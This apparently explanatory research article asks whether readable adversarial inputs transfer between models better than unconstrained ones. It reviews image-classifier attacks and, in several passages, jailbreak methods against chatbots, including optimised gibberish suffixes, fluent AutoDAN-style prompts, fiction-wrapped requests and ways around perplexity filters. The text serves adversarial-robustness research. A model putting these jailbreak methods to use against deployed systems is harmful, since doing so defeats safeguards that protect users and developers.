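# Do human-readable adversarial inputs transfer more reliably than unconstrained ones?

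## What do "readable", "unconstrained" and "transfer" mean?

An adversarial input is one that somebody designs to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. An attacker wants an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, to give a wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. If the model is a chatbot, the attacker usually wants help with something the developer trained it to refuse, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted this broad definition when many researchers counted only tiny changes to inputs that the model had handled correctly. Under the broad definition, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like.

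Some adversarial inputs, such as strings of punctuation and word fragments found by a computer search, look like nothing a person would write. Others are ordinary sentences or ordinary-looking pictures. One might expect the ordinary-looking kind to work on more models, because a strange string might exploit a quirk of the one model it came from, while a persuasive sentence might exploit something that every model learned from human writing. Testing this requires defining a few terms first, because image researchers and language researchers use some of them in opposite ways.

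### Source models, target models and transfer

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders who want to attack those models usually build the attack against a different model whose weights they have, called the source model (or surrogate), and then try it on the target model. The attack transfers if it also works on the target model.

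Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and gave the first evidence of transfer. In one of their tests, images built against one network fooled that network 100% of the time and two other networks 26.2% and 5.9% of the time. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that adversarial inputs also transfer between other kinds of classifier. They trained several kinds on handwritten digits and tested each one's adversarial inputs on the rest. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the inputs built against other kinds of model, while a neural network misclassified only between 1% and 38%. They also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, whose internals they could not see. They used 800 queries to each classifier to train a simple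 imitation of it, then built adversarial inputs against the imitation. The Amazon and Google classifiers misclassified 96% and 89% of these inputs, respectively.

Transfer is common in results like these, but it isn't guaranteed. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) constructed a variant of the digit task on which adversarial inputs fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. Two accurate models can therefore both be easy to fool, but with different inputs.

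People often confuse transfer with universality. An attack transfers if it also works on other models, and it is universal if it works on many images or many requests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change a classifier's label on most photographs. The pattern they computed for a network called VGG-19 changed that network's label on 77.8% of photographs, and the one for GoogLeNet did so on 78.9%, so the two were about equally universal. But the VGG-19 pattern transferred better, changing the label on 54% to 74% of photographs on five other networks, compared with 39% to 46% for the GoogLeNet pattern. In language research, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) adds to the confusion by calling certain attacks "not universal" because they did not carry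 over to other models.

### Three things people mean by "readable"

The word "readable", and its cousins "natural" and "imperceptible", cover three properties that can come apart.

"Readable" can mean that a person who sees the original and the altered version side by side can't tell them apart. It can also mean that the whole input is plausible enough to have turned up in ordinary use. Researchers often call such inputs on-manifold, because they picture natural images or texts as a thin surface inside the huge space of possible ones. Sometimes "readable" means that a person can see why the input works, as when a jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in a short story and the reader recognises the trick.

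| Adversarial input | Is the change invisible? | Is the whole input plausible? | Can a person see why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with faint computed noise | Yes | To the eye, though perhaps not statistically | No |
| Generated image of a digit that a classifier misreads | There is no original to compare | Yes, if the generator is good | Usually not |
| Film review with a few words swapped for synonyms | No | If the swaps are good | Usually not |
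| Request followed by a gibberish suffix | No | No | No |
| Request wrapped in a fictional story | No | Yes | Often |

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit. The most constrained attacker must make a change nobody can detect. A less constrained one may alter the input visibly if the content is preserved. In their example, someone pirates a boxing match and crops the video to get past a copyright filter, and viewers notice the cropping but don't care. Others may submit anything that would pass for a real input, or anything that has a required content, such as a cat, and the least constrained may submit anything at all. None of these rules depends on whether a person can see why the attack works. That property entered the discussion with jailbreaks, and it is probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a prompt can be in perfect English and still work for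 reasons no reader would guess.

Text also has no real equivalent of the tiny pixel changes that go unnoticed in a photograph, because a reader can see any changed word. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore proposes four requirements that an attack on text might have to meet instead: preserve the meaning, stay grammatical, keep most of the original characters or words, and avoid making a human reader suspicious. In the paper's human surveys, two leading synonym-swapping attacks often failed the requirements on meaning and suspicion. A method that aims for readable text doesn't always produce it, so somebody has to check the output.

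### Why "unconstrained" means opposite things

Image researchers call the faint-noise attack norm-bounded, because the attacker must keep the total size of the change, measured by a norm, under a fixed cap. They call an attack without this cap "unrestricted", though its images must still be recognisable to people. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image that the classifier labels differently from a human judge. This definition includes norm-bounded examples as a special case. Their images were not altered copies of labelled originals, so Song and colleagues showed each one to five paid annotators and used the majority vote as its label. The contest rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly let an attacker submit any picture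 that is unmistakably a bird or unmistakably a bicycle.

In language, unconstrained attacks are the ones that produce gibberish. The usual automated method searches for a suffix, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker appends to a request, and scores candidates only by their effect on the model. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) argues that the resulting suffixes are meaningless because nothing in the objective rewards fluency.

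Matching results by label therefore leads to the wrong comparisons. An "unrestricted" image is the visual counterpart of a fluent prompt, and norm-bounded noise is the counterpart of a gibberish suffix. Even this match is rough, because the noise leaves the underlying photograph recognisable, whereas the gibberish is plainly visible. It is safer to compare attacks by what the attacker was allowed to submit than by their labels.

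### An attack as a search over an allowed set

Most automated attacks have the same mathematical form. Let $S$ be the set of inputs the attacker allows, and let $L(f, x)$ be a score, usually called the loss, that grows as model $f$'s output on input $x$ gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attack is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in S} L(f_{\text{source}}, x)$$

or in words, the input in $S$ with the highest score on the source model. For a norm-bounded image attack, $S$ contains every picture within a fixed distance of a given photograph. For a gibberish suffix, $S$ might contain every string of twenty tokens, and for a readable one only the strings that pass as English.

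Suppose the attacker removes every unreadable input from $S$. The best input in the smaller set was also in the larger one, so the best score on the source model can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. This holds for the true maximum, which real searches rarely reach. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that allowing longer suffixes on the model Gemma-7B led on average to worse scores, although more tokens give the search more options. A tighter constraint may therefore occasionally improve the source score that a real search reaches.

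No such rule holds for the target model, because the attacker never used it in the search. In an invented example, a gibberish string scores 10 on the source and 1 on the target, one readable prompt scores 7 and 6, and another scores 5 and 2. Without constraints, the search picks the gibberish. Restricted to readable text, it picks the first prompt, which scores three points lower on the source but five points higher on the target. If the constraint also excluded that prompt, the search would pick the second, and the gain on the target would be only one point.

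The same thing happens when people train models. A model with too much freedom memorises quirks of its training data and does badly on new data, so engineers regularise it by penalising or forbidding complicated solutions, and accept a worse fit to the training data in return. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares crafting an adversarial input to training a model. The source model corresponds to the training data, the adversarial input to the parameters being fitted, and the black-box targets to the test data, so an attack can "overfit" its source model. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), one-step attacks underfit and do poorly even on the source model, while overfitted attacks rarely transfer.

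Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put some mathematics behind the analogy. They consider an attacker who builds one input against several source models at once, an ensemble attack. Write $L_E(z)$ for the average loss of input $z$ on those source models and $L_P(z)$ for its average loss over all the models that training could have produced. The attacker wants to maximise $L_P$ but can only compute $L_E$. Let $z^{*}$ be the input that is truly best across all models and $z$ the one the attacker finds. Yao and colleagues call the shortfall $L_P(z^{*}) - L_P(z)$ the transferability error, and they prove that

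$$L_P(z^{*}) - L_P(z) \le 2 \sup_{z'} |L_P(z') - L_E(z')|$$

where the right-hand side is twice the largest gap between the two averages. The argument is short. The attacker chose $z$ because it scores at least as well as $z^{*}$ on the source models. So $z$ can be worse across all models only to the extent that $L_E$ misjudged $z^{*}$, or misjudged $z$, and each misjudgement is at most the largest gap.

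Yao and colleagues use the bound to argue for using more source models and more varied ones, but it also applies to readability. The argument still works if the largest gap is taken only over the inputs the attacker allows. Shrinking that set cannot increase the largest gap, which favors constrained attacks, but it also cannot increase $L_P(z^{*})$, the best result available in the set. An attack can have almost no transferability error because none of its allowed inputs work on any model. To help, a constraint must remove inputs that look good only on the source and keep some that work widely. Whether readability does this is an empirical question that the algebra doesn't settle.

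Experiments on the size of the allowed set have given mixed results. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and found that a looser cap on the change made attacks stronger on the source without improving transfer. But when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their distortions, success rates on the other two networks rose from 26.2% and 5.9% to 98% and 43%. Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues suggest why a bigger change can help. On handwritten digits, an adversarial change had to be about 1.64 in size on average to push an image across the source network's decision boundary, where its label flips. A second network's boundary was only about 0.32 from the first, so a change of size 5 overshoots both. Shrinking the allowed set therefore does not always improve transfer, and it matters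 a great deal which inputs the constraint removes.

### Perplexity

To put a readability constraint on text into practice, a program needs a number for it. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

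$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

To calculate perplexity, a program takes the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.001, or about 5.6. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at each step. If all four tokens have probability 0.00001, the perplexity is 100,000. Gibberish has much higher perplexity than fluent text, so some defenders block any prompt above a threshold.

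An attacker can use the same probabilities during the search. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a readability term to the attack objective, so each new token has to both help the jailbreak and be a likely continuation. This limits the attacker's choice of token more at some points than at others. Many continuations read well after "by", but after "by inject" almost the only readable one is "ing".

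Perplexity is only a rough measure of readability. It depends on which model does the scoring, and according to the survey, papers on attacks typically use the target model itself, while papers on defences more often use one strong model for everything. Text can also have low perplexity without being meaningful. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* compares two methods that both produce nonsense, and one gets lower perplexity because its suffixes consist of formatting tokens. Averaging can also hide gibberish. If 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 100,000 follow 180 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity of the whole text is about 25. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which stretch of text they scored.

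### Three ways to measure transfer

The simplest measure of transfer is the attack success rate on the target model, which is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced what the attacker wanted. This rate needs a baseline because some models give harmful answers even without an attack. Meade and colleagues found that, without adversarial text, Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in a standard test set, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. A success rate of 40% would therefore be a gain of 8 percentage points on Koala and 40 on Llama. To account for this, they report the difference between the rates with and without the attack, and count any negative difference as zero.

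The fraction retained is an attack's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model. It measures how much of the attack's power depends on the source model. Gupta and colleagues define a similar "transfer ratio" for the harm an attack does to each model.

Consistency is how little results vary across targets and across repeated runs of the search. Automated searches involve random choices, so the same method can produce a good attack in one run and a poor one in the next. Meade and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of variation, calling a method reliable if most of its runs find a good attack, and transfer consistent if an attack built on one set of source models works on most other models. Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the pattern built on VGG-19 changed GoogLeNet's label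 on 53.6% of photographs, while the pattern built on GoogLeNet changed VGG-19's label on only 39.8%.

These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. For example, a gibberish attack might succeed 100% of the time on its source model and 10% on a target, while a readable attack succeeds 80% of the time on the source and 40% on the target. The gibberish attack is stronger on the source, but the readable one is four times as successful on the target and retains half of its source success rate, compared with a tenth for the gibberish attack. Someone who tested only on the source model would choose the attack that transfers worse.

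If the gibberish attack instead reached 45% on the target, it would beat the readable attack's 40% there but still retain a smaller share of its original success rate, 45% against 50%. The claim that readable attacks "transfer better" would then be true of the share retained but false of the success rate on the target.

The 40% could be an average over five target models. The readable attack might succeed 40% of the time on each model, or it might always work on two and never on the other three. An attacker who can retry will get through to all five models in the first case but only two in the second. Meade and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how many runs they made and to test on a large set of models.

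## Do natural-looking adversarial images transfer better between classifiers?

In the most recent tests on image classifiers, natural-looking edits made with an image generator fool models they weren't designed against more often than faint computed noise does, sometimes by a wide margin. These comparisons are loose, though, because the natural-looking images have often been changed more, and some no longer show what their label says.

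### How an on-manifold attack is made

An attacker who wants to keep images on-manifold needs a model of which images are natural, usually a neural network trained on many real images.

One option is to search inside an image generator. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent code, and a label $y$ into a picture $G(z, y)$. The attacker leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the code:

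$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} L(f_{\text{source}}, G(z, y))$$

The allowed set is now the set of pictures that the generator can produce. Song and colleagues attacked digit and face classifiers this way, and added two terms to the objective. The first kept the generator's input code near a random starting point, since otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The second favoured pictures that a separate classifier still assigned to the intended class. Without it, a search for a 3 that the source model classifies as an 8 could produce an actual 8.

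Another option is to start from a real photograph and restrict the direction of each step. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. They nudged each number in the code and recorded how the rebuilt picture changed, to estimate the directions in which a picture can move and stay natural. A picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, but the code allows only 128 directions. At every step of the attack, they computed the gradient and moved only along the part of it that lay within these directions.

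Many newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds noise to a compressed version of a photograph, changes the noisy version slightly, and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, then repeats this with different changes until the source classifier mislabels the result. Simpler attacks change only the photograph's colours.

### What staying on the manifold costs

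Shamir and colleagues measured how far each kind of attack had to move a picture before the classifier changed its label. On-manifold attacks had to move it 3.6 times as far as unconstrained ones on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), 6.2 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as far on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Attacks barred from the on-manifold directions had to move it only 1% to 3% farther than unconstrained ones.

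A short calculation accounts for most of this. Suppose the classifier's score changes roughly linearly near the photograph, with gradient $g$, and must fall by $m$ before the label flips. The shortest free step has length $m / \lVert g \rVert$. If the attacker may use only the on-manifold part of the gradient, $g_{\text{on}}$, the shortest step has length $m / \lVert g_{\text{on}} \rVert$, so the attack has to travel further by the factor

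$$R = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{on}} \rVert}$$

Shamir and colleagues measured this ratio for free attacks and got 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 on the three datasets, close to the penalties above. A random direction would give about $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ the number of allowed directions, which comes to 7, 4.9 and 6.5. So the penalty arises mostly because the restriction removes more than 95% of the directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the free attack moved off the manifold more than a random step would.

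The estimate of the manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's rebuilt pictures lay 7.9 units from the originals on average, while the on-manifold attack moved a picture by only 1.9. On ImageNet, the figures were 38.8 and 0.85. The attack therefore moved pictures parallel to a surface that was much further away than the distance it moved them, and on ImageNet the changes were too small for people to notice. These experiments are better evidence about the effect of restricting an attack's direction than about the effect of making pictures look natural.

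A natural-looking attack can even be stronger on its source model. A smaller set of allowed images is guaranteed not to raise the best score only if it lies inside the larger set, and images drawn from scratch do not lie within a small distance of any given photograph. Song and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained on norm-bounded noise to resist it. The best published noise attack fooled the classifier 10.4% of the time, while theirs succeeded 85.2% of the time, even though it also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

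### On-manifold examples as ordinary mistakes

Shamir and colleagues did not test transfer, and called it the main open problem for their account. A 2019 argument by Stutz, Hein and Schiele gives a clearer prediction. As Shamir and colleagues summarise it, on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a model makes on new, ordinary data. If so, an on-manifold attack is an efficient way to find images that the source model would have got wrong anyway.

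How well such pictures transfer then depends on how many mistakes the models share. Pictures that fool one classifier would fool another only at its ordinary error rate, perhaps 1% on digits, if the two erred independently, and every time if they made identical mistakes.

There are reasons to expect natural-looking adversarial images to transfer often between classifiers. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that many classifiers misread the same unaltered photographs. The usual explanation is that classifiers independently learn the same shortcuts from similar training data. A model that recognises sharks partly by the sea around them may fail on a shark lying on sand. Collins and colleagues examined a photograph in which a classifier mistook a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplough, apparently because it associated snowbanks with snowploughs.

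Song and colleagues' transfer test is a rough check of the prediction. They took the pictures that fooled the defended digit classifier, kept those that their annotators assigned to the intended digit, and tested five other classifiers on them. These misclassified between 4.9% and 22.9% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% to 4.2% of ordinary test digits, and each classifier's error rate was 5 to 10 times as high as on ordinary digits. The models evidently share some mistakes, as the argument requires, but each of the five still classified at least 77% of the pictures correctly. Some of the increase may have come from the generator, since its digits could be harder to read than real ones even without an attack.

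Song and colleagues then loosened the restriction by allowing a layer of computed noise on top of the generated picture. The success rate on the source model barely changed, going from 85.2% to 85.0%. On the other classifiers, the noise helped in four cases out of five, and the highest error rate rose from 22.9% to 37.0%. This is some evidence against the idea that noise merely overfits the source model. It doesn't refute that idea, because the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier with the 37.0% error rate had a mathematical guarantee only against changes of up to 0.1. They also didn't test how well a purely norm-bounded attack transfers, so the experiment can't show which kind of attack transfers better.

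### Head-to-head tests before 2025

Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) made this comparison directly in *OMG-ATTACK*. They predicted that on-manifold attacks would transfer better because they depend more on the data than on the model. They trained a network, without labels, to alter pictures in ways that disturb the source model's internal representation of them. The network also had to fool a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish altered pictures from real ones.

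On digits, their attack fooled three classifiers other than the source model 90% to 99.6% of the time, against 74% to 90% for the best norm-bounded attack. On traffic signs the gap was much larger, 58.9% against 11.8%, but their attack also fooled the source model about twice as often (67% against 34%).

Their results on photographs of birds are the most informative, because there the on-manifold attack was much weaker on the source model. It succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 93.9% for VMI-FGSM, the norm-bounded attack that transferred best. On one larger network, VMI-FGSM succeeded 54.2% of the time and the on-manifold attack 48.3%. On another, VMI-FGSM succeeded 46.0% of the time and the on-manifold attack 46.8%. The on-manifold attack therefore worked about as well on the new networks as on the source, while VMI-FGSM's success rate fell by over 40%. Even so, an attacker would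 have gained little or nothing by choosing the on-manifold attack.

It is also unclear whether the manifold constraint causes the better transfer. Bar Tal and colleagues tested an older attack, AdvGAN, which also trains a generator against a discriminator. It transferred worse than VMI-FGSM to all six unfamiliar classifiers, with success rates of only 9% on traffic signs and 18% to 20% on birds.

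How an attacker searches for adversarial images may matter more than which images are allowed. In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) followed the overfitting analogy and used its standard remedy, a validation set. They built each attack against three source models and enlarged the change in five stages, stopping once confidence in the true label had dropped on a separate group of three models. They did this for both norm-bounded noise and style edits, which alter a picture's colours and textures.

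The noise fooled an ordinary target model 69.4% of the time, or 82.5% with a stronger search method, compared with 58.3% for the style edits. Natural appearance alone had produced very little transfer. An earlier version of the style attack fooled the same target only 12.4% of the time, and an earlier recolouring attack 9.1%, despite succeeding against the source models 89.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues credit the style attack's improvement to two techniques from the norm-bounded literature: momentum, which smooths the direction of the search from step to step, and randomly resizing the picture during the search.

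Against defended models, the order reversed. Six of the targets had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial inputs, usually norm-bounded ones. The style edits lowered these models' accuracy by 30 to 56 percentage points, while the noise lowered it by at most 5 points on five of them and by 22 on the sixth. On all four targets without adversarial training, the stronger noise attack did more damage than the style edits. Style edits seem to have done better where developers had defended against noise, which helps an attacker but is a narrower advantage than better transfer in general.

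The same group entered its noise attack in a 2021 contest for "unrestricted" attacks, where human referees judged whether each picture kept its meaning and graded its quality from 1 to 5. The group came first out of 1,559 teams.

### Diffusion-based edits since 2025

NatADiff, an attack by Collins and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to generate images from scratch instead of altering photographs. While the model generates a tiger, for example, the attack steers the image slightly towards a mixture of the true class and a wrong one, and uses the source classifier's gradient to push it in the same direction. The aim is to produce the misleading cues that cause classifiers' ordinary mistakes.

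Each attack was run with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the source and tested on eight other classifiers. NatADiff fooled these 64% of the time on average when it could choose a wrong class similar to the true one. ACA and DiffAttack, which use diffusion models to edit existing photographs, averaged 50% and 42%, and a recolouring attack averaged 30%. The norm-bounded attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, averaged 7% and 8%, barely above the classifiers' 6% error rate on unaltered photographs. On ResNet-50 itself, PGD and AutoAttack were as strong as any other attack, at 99% and 100%.

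This looks decisive, but PGD and AutoAttack are tools for finding the strongest possible attack on the model at hand, and nothing in them encourages transfer. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, give norm-bounded noise a fairer chance. Their two noise attacks, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, are both designed for transfer, and DI-FGSM uses the random resizing that also helped the style edits. IDATA is a diffusion-based editor that confines its changes to the broad, low-frequency structure of a picture's code. Pan and colleagues built every attack on each of four source models and tried it on ten others. The table gives the average success rate on those ten, as a percentage. (The published averages for Inception-v3 include the source model, so that row is recalculated from the individual results.)

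| Source model | DI-FGSM (noise) | PI-FGSM (noise) | ReColorAdv (colour) | cAdv (colour) | DiffAttack (diffusion) | IDATA (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 34.6 | 37.6 |
| Swin-B | 45.8 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| Mixer-B | 30.9 | 25.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 53.1 | 56.6 |

Colour edits, which look natural enough when done well, did no better than noise overall. IDATA beat the better noise attack from every source classifier, by 5 to 26 points. Its lead was 9 to 22 points on two specialised datasets, one of bird species and one of car models.

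IDATA's advantage appeared mostly on models whose architecture differed from the source model's. Noise made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19, another convolutional network, 76% of the time, compared with 79% for IDATA. On Inception-v3, PI-FGSM did better than IDATA, 76% to 71%. But on Swin-B, a transformer, PI-FGSM succeeded only 22.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% for IDATA. Collins and colleagues suggest that noise attacks exploit small regions near natural images where a model makes errors, and that these regions need not be the same across architectures.

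The noise attacks in this test are several years old, and a better one might narrow the gap. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, switching to a stronger noise method added 13 points on the target, about as much as IDATA's lead when transferring from ResNet-50.

Pan and colleagues also tested their attack with and without the low-frequency restriction, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The restriction made the changes less visible, but the attack transferred slightly worse, with average success falling from 67.3% to 65.0%. They nevertheless describe the restriction as improving transfer, and it may do so when the attacks compared are equally visible.

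### Bigger changes, wrong labels and damaged pictures

A fair test would compare natural-looking attacks with noise designed for transfer, make both kinds of change the same size, and have people confirm that each picture still shows its original class. None of these studies did all three.

| Study | Was norm-bounded noise tried on the same targets? | Was the size of the change matched? | Did people check the labels? |
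|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Yes, every picture in the transfer test |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, designed for transfer | No | Only in the contest, for the noise attack |
| Bar Tal and colleagues | Yes, some designed for transfer | Roughly, but in different norms | No |
| Collins and colleagues | Yes, but not designed for transfer | No | Yes, for a sample |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes, designed for transfer | Roughly, by an automatic measure | Relied on automatic measures |

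A larger change can push an image past several models' decision boundaries at once, and natural-looking edits are often very large when measured in pixels. Repainting a wall, for example, greatly alters thousands of pixels but leaves the scene recognisable. Holding all attacks to the same pixel distance would therefore put natural-looking edits at a disadvantage, and researchers disagree about what to match instead. Bar Tal and colleagues set the same numerical limit for every attack, but applied it to the average change per pixel in their own attack and to each pixel separately in most of the others. Limiting only the average lets an attacker concentrate the change where it does most harm. They acknowledge that the comparison may not be balanced.

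Pan and colleagues used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person. With ResNet-50 as the source, IDATA scored 0.133, close to the 0.143 and 0.136 of the two noise attacks. But IDATA minimises LPIPS as part of its objective, so its low score is expected. DiffAttack is probably the better comparison, because it preserves the picture by other means. Its distance was 0.137, almost the same as PI-FGSM's, yet it transferred 12 points better. This is the best evidence in these studies that diffusion-based edits transfer better for reasons other than their size. ACA reached similar success, but with a distance of 0.378, nearly three times as large.

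A more basic problem is that an attack can change what a picture shows. If it turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, every good classifier will label it a dog, and counting those labels as errors will give perfect transfer. When Collins and colleagues blended in more of the wrong class, average success on the eight other classifiers rose steadily from 47% to 66%, but at high settings some pictures contained both classes and others only the wrong one. They therefore used a low setting for their main results and showed 60 of the resulting pictures to 22 people, who saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. That is reassuring, although they limited the study to 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000. Bar Tal and colleagues counted any change of prediction as a success and concede that some of their altered digits look different to people, so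 their near-perfect transfer on digits deserves some suspicion.

Generated pictures may also be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the attack. AdvClass, one of the methods that Collins and colleagues tested, guides a diffusion model with the source classifier's gradient but doesn't blend in the wrong class. When it targeted a random wrong class, it fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and the other eight classifiers 31% of the time on average. They then averaged each classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the pictures, a defence that disrupts delicate noise. The success rate fell to 35% on ResNet-50 but only to 30% on the others. Most likely, the attack itself barely transferred, and the other classifiers were misclassifying about 30% of the generated pictures anyway.

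A second result supports the same conclusion. PGD's noisy photographs fooled the other eight classifiers 7% of the time, and 22% of the time after a diffusion model redrew them to try to remove the noise. Redrawing a picture can evidently confuse classifiers by itself, so a diffusion-based attack should be compared with the error rate on pictures that the same model has drawn or redrawn without any attack. Collins and colleagues' 6% baseline comes from real photographs instead.

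A crude correction to NatADiff's 64% would subtract the 9% of pictures in which people did not see the intended class and the 31% that other classifiers may misclassify anyway. That leaves about 24%, which is probably too low because the two groups overlap. Even 24% is well above what PGD and AutoAttack achieved, but nobody has yet compared NatADiff with noise designed for transfer on the same eight classifiers.

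## Why do images that fool many models begin to look meaningful?

Some attackers restrict their search to natural-looking images in the hope that these will transfer better. But attackers who ignore appearance and only try to make an image work across many models or viewing conditions also seem to end up, sometimes, with images that resemble the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) collects examples. In a well-known picture, faint noise makes a classifier label a panda a gibbon. The noise has no recognisable structure even when magnified, and it has only a limited effect on other models. By contrast, a cat photograph altered to be classified as "computer" even after rotation and rescaling has computer-like shapes in it, and a sticker designed to be classified as "toaster" from many viewpoints looks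 rather like a toaster.

Elsayed and colleagues also altered one cat photograph so that models would classify it as a dog, using between one and ten source models. The more models they used, the more the result looked like a dog. This is only an illustration, because they chose a cat that already resembled a dog and nobody rated the pictures.

The features that many models share may be the ones people use, in which case readability would predict transfer well. But models might also share many features that people can't see.

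### Shared features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers rely heavily on patterns of this invisible kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

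$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

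Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets to separate the two kinds of feature. For the robust set, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until its representation in an adversarially trained network matched that of a training image, then gave it the training image's label. The new pictures contained mainly the features that the adversarially trained network used. An ordinary network trained on them, without adversarial training, was fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to make the pictures, networks trained on the result were accurate but had almost no resistance.

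Ilyas and colleagues built another training set, which looks entirely mislabelled. They picked a wrong class for each photograph, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels. In the stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible content would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. Instead, accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, and 64.4% on a subset of ImageNet. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% and 87.9%, respectively. The perturbations, which look like noise to people, evidently carry information about the classes.

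Ilyas and colleagues used the same training set to test transfer. They made the perturbations with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that then classified normal photographs most accurately were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often when they were given standard training instead. This is consistent with attacks transferring between models that learn the same non-robust features, but five architectures are a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same ranking. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations designed not to transfer and found that networks could not learn the classes from them.

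So an adversarial input doesn't have to be readable to transfer. Two models can learn the same feature because it predicts the label in the data they both learned from, whether or not a person would notice it.

Models share these features only to a limited extent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to a network trained under a different paradigm, and that attacks hardly transfer between paradigms. Some adversarial images may not use such features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these images "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

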